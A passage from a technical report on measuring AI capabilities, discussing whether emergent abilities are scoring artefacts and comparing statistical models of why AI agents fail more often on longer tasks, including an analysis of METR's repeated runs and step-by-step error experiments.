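| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the jump. With 100 questions, a model in either of the first two rows would probably get none right and appear to lack the ability. The formula treats digits as independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is not true.

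"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring method can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. It used the GPT-3 family, four OpenAI models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy on answers with four or five digits jumped as the models grew. When the same outputs were rescored by counting the wrong tokens (the small chunks of text that a model writes), performance improved steadily instead. With extra test questions, even the smallest model scored better than chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, where two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities: whether the answer exactly matched the right one, and whether the model gave the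 correct option the highest probability.

These results show that accuracy can jump without a jump in the underlying process, but not that the process improves gradually on every question. The count of wrong digits is averaged over many questions, so it would fall smoothly even if each question flipped from ten wrong digits to none at its own model size. Testing for this would require plotting the chance of getting each digit right, separately for each question, across many model sizes. With only four sizes, the largest 500 times the smallest, the gaps are too wide to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

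In one respect averages are more informative about jumps than about smoothness. The slope of an average curve at any model size is the average of the slopes for the separate items. Averaging therefore can't produce a rise steeper than that of the steepest item, and a sharp rise in an average means that a good share of the items rose together. (A jump that the scoring rule has put into every item's curve will survive averaging too, so this helps only with continuous scores.)

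*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plots performance against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of against model size. It reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, for snapshots of models taken during training. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities) all began to improve only once the loss had dropped below a certain level. The last two scores are continuous, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't explain the bend in their curves. Something that many questions have in common could explain it, such as the need to match an answer to its letter. A model that had just learned to do this would improve on all of those questions at once, even if it knew no more about the subjects.

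*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who studied 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. The number of models is an improvement on earlier evidence, which came from a few prominent model families. But each data point is still a benchmark score, and if each question flips from wrong to right at a different point, the benchmark's curve will look smooth however many models the study includes.

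*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a mixture of questions can also create the appearance of a threshold. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard. As models grow, their total score climbs towards 50%, levels off once they solve the easy half, and climbs again as they start to solve the hard half. The second climb looks like a new ability, but plotting the halves separately shows that each improved along an ordinary gentle curve.

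*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learned it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of new abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is over whether to score each digit of a sum or only the whole answer. Per-question curves can't settle that, though they can show where the improvement happened. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for nine right digits out of ten, so for that person the jump in accuracy is a real change in performance, but it isn't evidence that the model calculates in a new way.

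### Smooth loss as a sum of abrupt gains

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, roughly as a power law in the number of parameters. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this smooth curve is the sum of many sudden gains. In this account, predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

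Suppose the quantum in place j on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to j^(−(α + 1)), where α is a positive number, and that learning any quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. After a model has learned the first n quanta, its excess loss comes from all the others:

excess loss ∝ Σ j^(−(α + 1)), summed over j > n, ≈ n^(−α)/α.

This is a power law in n. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the loss also falls as a power law in model size. With α = 0.4, a model ten times larger has about 40% as much excess loss. As with repeated attempts, the exponent comes from a distribution, in this case the distribution of how often the quanta are useful.

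To check that real networks could behave like this, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular binary digits, out of 100, was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following the power law above with α = 0.4. The average loss fell smoothly with more data or a wider network. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks. The experiment shows that the mechanism works when the data have the right structure, but the researchers built that structure in.

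As a harder test, the researchers measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The researchers left the largest model out of the fit because it departed from the trend. They then inspected many loss curves for single tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes.

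These curves count against the simplest version of the proposal, in which each prediction depends on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, which larger models acquire one after another. That may be right, but it brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because dozens of small sudden gains on one token produce nearly the same curve as gradual improvement. Testing models closer together in size would help with the tokens whose loss seems to drop all at once. If such a drop depends on a single quantum, it should stay just as large between two models of almost the same size, whereas a gradual improvement would divide into smaller steps.

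## Rival explanations of why AI agents fail on longer tasks

AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR's success curves show how fast the success rate falls. Researchers have proposed several explanations, each with a formula for the curve. Some of the formulas are so similar that METR's data isn't enough to choose between them. The explanations still differ on what the agent is doing, particularly on whether its risk of failing changes as it works through a task.

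In the formulas below, t is the time a task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and S(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds.

### A chain of steps

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard. It runs the same small risk of failing in every minute of human work, however much of the task it has already finished. This would happen if a task were a long chain of small steps, with the same chance of failure at each step and no way to recover from a failed one. Success then falls exponentially:

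S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work may not manage two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Dividing a task into parts doesn't change the overall risk, so one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

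The only adjustable number in this formula is h, so the formula fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon must be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. He also drew exponential curves through METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, though he ran no formal test.

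The ratio was also too low for other agents. METR's two horizons differ by a factor of four to six, while Ord's formula predicts a factor of about three. This evidence isn't decisive, because two measurement faults described in Alexander Barry's research note for METR (2026) lower the ratio regardless of how the agents perform. First, the human times are noisy, and about one attempt in five differs from the task's estimated true length by more than a factor of three. Second, until March 2026 METR's fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow.

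Very few of METR's tasks punish single mistakes, according to Kwa and colleagues, so an unforgiving chain of steps describes them poorly. Newer agents also appear to recover from mistakes more often. In Kwa and colleagues' transcripts of failed runs, an agent built on a 2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, compared with 2 of 32 for an agent built on o1, a later OpenAI model. Ord's formula could still hold if "failing" means making a mistake that the agent never repairs, but we would then need another reason to expect the risk of such mistakes to stay constant.

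### The hardest step

Hilton offers an alternative explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord. A longer task has more steps, so it is more likely to include a very hard one. Hilton simplifies this by assuming that only the hardest step matters.

Imagine drawing n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the agent, all from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its largest number is higher than the task's largest. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the largest of all, so

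S = n_M / (n_M + n_T).

A stronger agent gets more draws, and so does a harder task. If n_T is proportional to human time, the formula becomes

S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h).

This is METR's logistic curve with a particular slope. Written with natural logarithms, METR's curve is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), and Hilton's account requires β to be 1. (The one-hour agent used earlier to illustrate time horizons had a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, which makes its β 0.6/ln 2, or 0.87.)

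Hilton checked this prediction against the slopes METR had fitted for 14 models. They ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and all but two were below 1. Hilton attributes the low slopes to noise in the human times, which flattens a fitted curve. Noise would flatten an exponential curve too, so Ord could give the same explanation. But an exponential curve is steeper before noise is added, with a slope at the 50% point equivalent to a β of about 1.4, so Ord's account needs more noise than Hilton's to match the data.

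Hilton acknowledges that agents also fail on steps easier than the hardest one. In a reply to the post, Ord found it odd to compare only the two largest numbers. He thought it more natural to model the agent as facing the steps one by one, with a different chance of success at each. His constant hazard would then be the special case where all steps are equally hard, and Hilton's account would be close to the case where one step is much harder than the rest. Hilton agreed that the ideal model would allow longer tasks to have both more steps and harder steps, but he expected the data to be too noisy to fit such a model in the near future.

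### A falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) doubted that the hazard would be constant, since in biology it rarely is. People are more likely to die in infancy, for example, than in the years that follow. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The number s sets the time scale. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ − 1), so the shape κ determines how it changes over time. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. With a κ of 0.6, the hazard at 100 minutes is about 40% of the hazard at 10 minutes.

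Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human participants. He took this to mean that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute, and that this risk falls more steeply for people because they are better at correcting errors. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout, but their κ was not clearly different from that of less capable models.

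These results led Ord to withdraw his earlier hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the exponential is a special case of the Weibull curve. He concluded that the hazard rates of agents "systematically decline as the task goes on".

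### METR's curve as a summary

METR uses its logistic curve for practical reasons and doesn't present it as a description of how agents fail. In a METR note on the limits of time horizons (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that the curve is easy to understand and quick enough to fit about 300,000 times when estimating uncertainty, and that METR has too few tasks to fit a curve with many more parameters.

The fitted curve has a single slope, so results on short tasks affect its estimates for long ones. Barry replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow. Without them it became steeper, so it crossed 50% earlier, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.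 The fitted slope, β, therefore depends partly on occasional failures on easy tasks, which makes it a poor guide to what happens during long ones.

### How well the curves fit

The table compares the four formulas for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The Weibull curve has a κ of 0.6, which Ord gives as typical of Hamilton's estimates.

| Formula | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
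|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 6% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Hardest step (β = 1) | 80% | 20% | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Weibull (κ = 0.6) | 74% | 20% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Logistic (β = 0.87) | 77% | 23% | 12 minutes | 18 seconds |

Only the constant hazard predicts a clearly different success rate on four-hour tasks. A tester would need several hundred independent tasks of about that length to tell a success rate of 20% from one of 23%, and METR's whole suite has 228 tasks of all lengths.

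The formal comparisons were also close. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven of the 14 models in Hamilton's analysis, and the logistic curve for the rest. The logistic curve was slightly better on his overall measure of fit. Barry compared a wider range of curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining tasks, and predicting the results on the family left out. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual logistic curve.

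Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each model on 11 of 12 measures. This fits Hilton's account, which implies that models should have similar slopes, but it also fits Ord's constant hazard, which gives every agent a curve of the same shape. The shared slope may have predicted better simply because METR has too little data to estimate separate ones.

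The formulas differ most at very high success rates. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's. This factor depends on the fitted shapes, and is about six for the two curves in the table. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he accepts that the data don't favour it and considers 99% horizons very uncertain.

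Better data on this would be hard to get. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of human completion times, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Constant hazards behind a falling curve

METR's success curves don't record when in a run the agent failed, and the one-hour and four-hour results come from different tasks. Hamilton warned that these data barely separate a task's length from its difficulty. If the hazard falls along the curve, the cause may be differences between tasks rather than a change during any of them.

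A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose every task has its own constant hazard λ, so that the agent completes it with probability e^(−λt). Suppose also that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, and that this distribution is the same for tasks of every length. Its density is h × e^(−hλ), which means that low hazards are common and very high ones are rare. The average success rate on tasks of human time t is then

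∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × h × e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h).

This is exactly Hilton's formula, even though on each task the agent now fails in the way Ord proposed in 2025. We therefore can't use success curves alone to tell the two accounts apart.

The hazard of the average curve is 1/(h + t). For an agent with a one-hour horizon, it falls to half its starting value at one hour and to a fifth at four hours, even though each task's hazard stays constant, because the four-hour tasks the agent completes are mostly those with a low λ. GPT-5's mixed results on tasks of about two hours showed that tasks that take humans equally long do differ in difficulty. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) refitted METR's results with an item response model that allows for this.

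In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Ord noted that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Averaging their exponential curves would produce a curve whose hazard appears to decline, even if the hazard were constant on every task. Such a mixture would produce the observed κ below 1 for every model, but Ord's 2026 post doesn't return to this possibility. Hamilton's estimates are good evidence that the success curve isn't exponential, but they don't show that the hazard declines within a task.

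If an agent has worked successfully for an hour, both accounts give us reason to be more confident that it will finish. If the hazard falls within tasks, the agent has become less likely to fail, whereas if hazards are constant but differ between tasks, we have only learned that this task is probably one of the easier ones. The distinction matters more to developers. Hamilton suggested training agents to reduce their hazard over the course of a task, as people seem to do. But if the decline comes from differences between tasks, the success curve is not evidence that people do this, and developers might gain more by finding out what makes some tasks so risky.

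The comparison with people has further problems. METR's human curve averages over people of different abilities as well as different tasks, and Ord noted in 2025 that this alone could make it fall more slowly than an exponential. METR's payment scheme also affected the results. Kwa and colleagues report that it rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early to move on to tasks with better expected earnings. The participants' 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. If some of them gave up on short tasks they could have finished, the curve would be flatter and κ lower, regardless of their ability to correct errors.

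### A lower bound on how the hazard changes

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out which kinds of hazard could lie behind a given success curve. Suppose the agent completes a task with probability

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).

Here k describes how the hazard changes within each task, as κ does for the average curve. Z is the task's hidden difficulty, which varies from task to task but has the same distribution at every human time. Zhao proved that a logistic curve with slope β can arise if and only if k is at least β.

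The case k = β follows from the calculation above. If Z is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and s = h, the average success rate is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). A larger k also works, but only if a few tasks are so hard that the average of Z is infinite.

The exponent k can't be smaller than β, because the failure rate on very short tasks would then fall too slowly to match the logistic curve. The chance of failing a very short task is about Z × (t/s)^k, so the average failure rate can't shrink faster than t^k as tasks get shorter. On the logistic curve, it shrinks like t^β. If k were 0.5 and β were 1, making the tasks 100 times shorter would cut the failure rate on each by a factor of 10, while the rate on the logistic curve would fall by a factor of 100. No mixture of tasks can make up the difference, because mixing tasks of different difficulty can only make a curve shallower.

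For example, Zhao shows that all of the following produce exactly the same logistic curve, with a β of 0.8, if the hidden difficulties have a suitable distribution:

| Shape within each task | Change in hazard from 10 to 100 minutes |
|---|---|
| k = 0.8 | Falls by 37% |
| k = 1 | Stays the same |
| k = 2 | Rises tenfold |

The same bound applies to Weibull curves, so a fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but the Weibull fit to the mixture gave a κ of 0.53. In Hamilton's comparison of people and agents, if k is at least 0.37 for people and at least 0.6 for agents, either group could still have the higher k.

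A slope β above 1 would be more informative, because k would then have to be above 1 too, which means the hazard rises within tasks. β is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Zhao's estimates from METR's public data conflict. With METR's first set of 170 tasks, β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including GPT-5 at 1.11. With the later set of 228 tasks, it was above 1 for only one of 20 models, and GPT-5's value was 0.79. Zhao gives no margins of error for these slopes, and changing the set of tasks moved GPT-5 from above 1 to below it, so neither GPT-5 figure is strong evidence about how the agent works.

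The bound also depends on hidden difficulty having the same distribution at every task length, which is probably not true of METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Longer tasks tended to have more of these features, and each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than predicted from the task's length. If longer tasks are harder in ways like these, the average curve could be steeper than the curve for any single task, and k could be smaller than β.

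Even if k were known, it would describe the course of a task only if a task of t minutes carries the same risks as the first t minutes of a longer one, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Success curves can't test this assumption, because each task has only one length. Recordings of METR's human participants give some reason to doubt it. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task therefore includes reading, doing and submitting, whereas someone ten minutes into a two-hour task may still be reading. This may also partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

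Without the prefix assumption, k might be above 1 simply because longer tasks pose disproportionately harder problems, even if the agent's risk of failing stays the same throughout each task. Repeated runs of the same task can narrow the range of k, but they don't remove this ambiguity.

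## What repeated runs of the same task reveal

Giving the same problems twice distinguished the recaller from the calculator in the arithmetic test. Repeated runs of long tasks can similarly show whether an agent fails because some tasks are far too hard for it or because it slips at random in tasks it could have finished.

When METR runs an agent on the same task repeatedly, the runs usually all have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian grouped each agent's runs by task and found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of the groups. The figure would have been about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the agent and on how long the task takes a human.

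An agent's runs on the same task agree partly because some tasks are hard for every agent. But even after estimating each task's difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian needed an extra quantity to describe how strongly one agent's runs on a task agree, because a single ability score doesn't capture which tasks an agent is good at. In their model, we therefore learn much less about an agent from six runs on one task than from one run on each of six tasks.

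*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar pattern on Toolathlon, a benchmark of realistic tasks that agents carry out with software tools. Lee compared three runs of each of 22 models on each of 108 tasks. The model succeeded every time in 12.5% of these model-task pairs, failed every time in 65.0%, and had mixed results in 22.5%.

Agreement between runs shows that tasks differ, but not whether the hazard changes during a task. Economists face the same problem with unemployment data. The longer people have been out of work, the less likely they are to find a job in the next month. Unemployment itself may be reducing their chances, which economists call true duration dependence. But people who find work easily also leave the group early, so the average chance would fall even if no individual's chance changed. This is spurious duration dependence, and it corresponds to tasks whose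 hazards differ but stay constant.

Zhao points to two solutions in economics. Elbers and Ridder (1982) and Heckman and Singer (1984) used people's recorded characteristics to separate the two kinds of dependence when each person had only one spell of unemployment. Honoré (1993) used several spells per person, which requires weaker assumptions. Repeated runs of a task resemble repeated spells, but they contain less information because METR's data show only whether the agent had succeeded by the end of the task, whereas an economist knows how long each spell lasted.

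### The two-run success curve

Zhao's method compares the usual success curve with a curve of two-run success rates. It starts from the model of hidden difficulty described earlier:

1. A task of human time t has a hidden difficulty Z, and the agent completes it with probability exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).
2. Runs are independent once the task is fixed, so two runs both succeed with the square of this probability, exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k).
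3. Since 2 × (t/s)^k = (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k, this is also the chance of completing, in one run, a task with the same Z that takes 2^(1/k) times as long.
4. Hidden difficulty has the same distribution at every human time, so the same relation holds for the averages over tasks.

The two-run success rate at t therefore equals the one-run success rate at 2^(1/k) × t. The tester doesn't need to know how hidden difficulty varies between tasks, because the same distribution appears on both sides of the equation.

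With a constant hazard, k is 1 and the factor is 2, so two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the second hour of the long task is safer than the first, so the two short runs are riskier than the long one; if the hazard rises, they are less risky.

Take the success curve with β = 0.8 that three different values of k could produce. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the two-run success rates differ:

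| k | Hazard within a task | Both runs succeed on one-hour tasks | Task length at which both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 0.33 | 25 minutes |
| 1 | Stays the same | 0.36 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | Rises | 0.43 | 42 minutes |

As k grows, the two-run rate on one-hour tasks approaches 0.50, the value for an agent that always succeeds on half of these tasks and always fails on the rest.

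These differences are small, so testers need many tasks to detect them. A tester who runs each one-hour task twice needs about 90 tasks to reach expected odds of 100 to 1 against a constant hazard if k is really 2, and about 480 if k is really 0.8.

The direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact formula for the hazard. Zhao shows that the two-run rate at t always equals the one-run rate at the human time when the accumulated hazard is twice its value at t. If the average hazard per minute never increases, that time is at least 2t. A factor below 2 is therefore evidence that the average hazard rises over at least part of the range.

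### Chains of steps and hardest steps

Ord's account assumes a constant hazard within each task. If that hazard varies suitably between tasks, the account produces the same success curve as Hilton's, in which only the hardest step matters. The following calculation shows that repeated runs can distinguish the two accounts. It is this report's own extension of their formulas, not a result from Ord, Hilton or Zhao.

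Let u = t/h, the human time of a task divided by the agent's horizon, so that both accounts give a one-run success rate of 1/(1 + u). For the chain of steps, k is 1, so the two-run rate is the one-run rate at twice the length:

1/(1 + 2u).

For the hardest step, suppose the task keeps the same random numbers in both runs, while the agent draws new ones each time. Both runs succeed if each run's largest number beats the task's. The largest number overall comes from one of the two runs with probability 2/(2 + u). The other run then beats the task with probability 1/(1 + u), so the two-run rate is

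2/((1 + u)(2 + u)).

| Human time | One run succeeds | Both succeed, chain of steps | Both succeed, hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the horizon | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| The horizon | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Twice the horizon | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Four times the horizon | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Repeating tasks at the agent's horizon doesn't help with this comparison, no matter how many tasks there are. With tasks four times as long as the horizon, running about 150 of them twice each would give expected odds of 100 to 1.

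The result depends on which part of the process is random. If the agent's numbers also stayed the same from run to run, every pair of runs would agree, so the two-run rate would equal the one-run rate. Hilton's formula for a single run would not change.

This example also shows a problem with estimating k. Under Hilton's hardest-step account, the two-run rate at t equals the one-run rate at (3 + u)/2 times t. That factor is below 2 for tasks shorter than the horizon and above 2 for longer ones. A tester who used mostly short tasks would therefore estimate a k above 1 and infer a rising hazard, although the account doesn't involve the passage of time.

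### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data sets, one with 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, the other with 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The sets share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests. The analysis covered models that METR had run more than once on each of at least 60 tasks.

For each task, the two-run success rate is the share of pairs of runs in which both runs succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, 6 of the 15 possible pairs contain two successes, so the rate is 0.40. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.44, but this method gives results that are too high on average because of chance variation between runs.

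Zhao fitted a logistic curve to the one-run success rates, then slid it sideways without changing its slope until it matched the two-run rates. The size of this shift, measured in doublings of human time, estimates 1/k. If 1/k is 1, the hazard is constant; below 1 it is rising, and above 1 it is falling. To get 95% intervals, Zhao repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly resampled families of tasks.

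Four models had horizons of at least 100 minutes in both sets, which was the threshold for counting as a frontier model. Their estimates of 1/k were:

| Model | 170-task set (95% interval) | 228-task set (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.39 (0.18 to 0.71) | 0.52 (0.29 to 0.85) |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.48) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.45 (0.21 to 0.80) | 0.36 (0.21 to 0.56) |
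| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.57) | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.85) |

No model's interval lay entirely above 1 in any main version of the analysis. The repeated runs therefore don't support Hamilton and Ord's claim that the hazard falls within tasks. Zhao treats this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one.

For frontier models, the estimates point towards a rising hazard. In the main analysis, the interval was entirely below 1 for all five models in the 170-task set and for nine of ten in the 228-task set. But the result in the larger set depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao found no interval entirely below 1 among the ten for tasks that people had completed while being timed, or among the six available for tasks with estimated times.

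Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all eligible models in the 228-task set, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. The last figure covers fewer models, so the three aren't strictly comparable. Still, if both kinds of task give higher values separately than together, combining them may itself be lowering the estimate.

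Some of the values are also extreme enough to call for caution. Taken literally, GPT-5's value of 0.27 in the 170-task set means that its hazard 100 minutes into a task is about 500 times its hazard at 10 minutes. Even the upper end of the interval implies a twelvefold rise. The hardest-step account could produce values below 1 for an agent whose horizon is longer than most of the tasks, but with β = 1 they would never fall below about 0.58. It therefore can't explain GPT-5's result by itself.

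Triples of runs partially check the formula, which predicts that the curve for three successes lies 1.58 times as far from the one-run curve as the curve for two does. The two estimates of k differed significantly for 5 of 20 models in the 228-task set and 3 of 31 in the 170-task set. Only one of those eight was a frontier model, so the formula may fit frontier models better than some of the others.

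### What could distort the estimates

The proof assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed. Runs launched together may share a server fault, or the model may produce nearly the same output each time. Either would make pairs agree more often, and the hazard would then appear to rise. In one of Zhao's examples, a leftover correlation of 0.1 between runs makes a true 1/k of 0.50 appear to be 0.37.

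Zhao checked for this by comparing runs that METR started around the same time with runs from different batches. On average, pairs from the same batch didn't agree noticeably more often than pairs from different batches. But the check would detect an extra correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time. For frontier models in the 170-task set, it couldn't rule out a correlation large enough to cancel the result.

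A better safeguard is to use only pairs of runs from different batches. All five frontier models in the 170-task set still had intervals below 1, as did three of the five models in the 228-task set that had enough such pairs. This restriction removes the effect of faults within a batch, but not the effect of anything that makes runs in separate batches agree.

Selective reruns can also bias the estimate. Suppose the hazard is constant, so the true value of 1/k is 1, but testers keep each task in the data with a probability equal to the agent's chance of completing it. The method then gives an estimate of 1.73. If they instead keep tasks in proportion to the agent's chance of failing, it gives 1.14. Either kind of selection would hide a rising hazard, but other kinds could have the opposite effect. METR's results alone can't show whether such selection occurred.

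A tester who wants to study hazards should keep every task, including those that every model solves or that none solves. These tasks don't help to rank the models, but they are part of the spread of hidden difficulty. In Zhao's example, dropping them changes the estimate from 1 to 1.69.

The mix of tasks may also change with length. If short tasks come mostly from one collection and long ones from another, differences between the collections affect the distance between the curves. In Zhao's examples, a true 1/k of 0.50 was estimated as 0.70 with one mixture and 0.32 with another. The method also requires hidden difficulty to have the same distribution at every length, but METR's longer tasks tend to be messier.

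Noise in the human times is less of a threat to the frontier result. If each recorded time is the true time plus random error, the one-run curve becomes shallower and the estimated distance grows, which makes a rising hazard harder to detect. An exploratory correction for this lowered the median 1/k for frontier models from 0.52 to 0.43 in the 228-task set. If the true times instead scatter around the recorded ones, the distance needs no correction.

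To find out whether a k above 1 means that the hazard rises during a task, testers have to vary the length of the same task or record errors as they happen. More runs would not test the prefix assumption that a long task behaves like a short one continued.

### Experiments that record each step

In an artificial task, researchers can repeat one operation any number of times, so a 50-step task is the first half of a 100-step task. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models tasks such as replacing letters in a string or adding integers. If the chance of an error is the same at every step, a model that gets 90% of 100-step sequences right should get 81% of 200-step sequences right. Accuracy fell faster than this and collapsed around a characteristic length, and the results contradicted the assumption of independent errors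 for every model and task in the study.

Hidden differences between sequences can't explain a rise in the average hazard, because mixing sequences with different constant hazards makes the average fall. The hazard must therefore rise within at least some sequences.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) investigated why errors become more common. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

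All the models except the two smallest got the first turn right, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns without one.

The researchers also scored each addition separately. If a model's total was wrong but it added the next number correctly, that turn counted as correct, so one early mistake couldn't make all the later turns look wrong. Accuracy on single turns still fell as the task went on. In separate tests, the models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly. The difficulty came mainly from keeping the running total while doing both.

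The decline had two likely causes. The growing conversation might make the task harder, or models might make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' previous answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

Even when the history was all correct, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but they too did worse after an incorrect one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Because they set the number of earlier errors themselves, the result can't be due to some sequences being harder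 than others.

Self-conditioning doesn't raise the hazard in a task that fails at the first mistake, because a run that hasn't failed yet has no mistakes in its history to cause others. In the running-sum task, only the decline after a correct history is relevant to the chance of a first mistake, and that decline was small for the largest models. Self-conditioning matters more when an agent can recover from mistakes, as METR's agents often can, because each mistake then makes recovery less likely.

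The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Hiding older turns from a model without such reasoning also helped, while asking models to check their previous total had mixed results.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying itself, or it may have misunderstood the task from the start and would have made the same mistake with a clean history.

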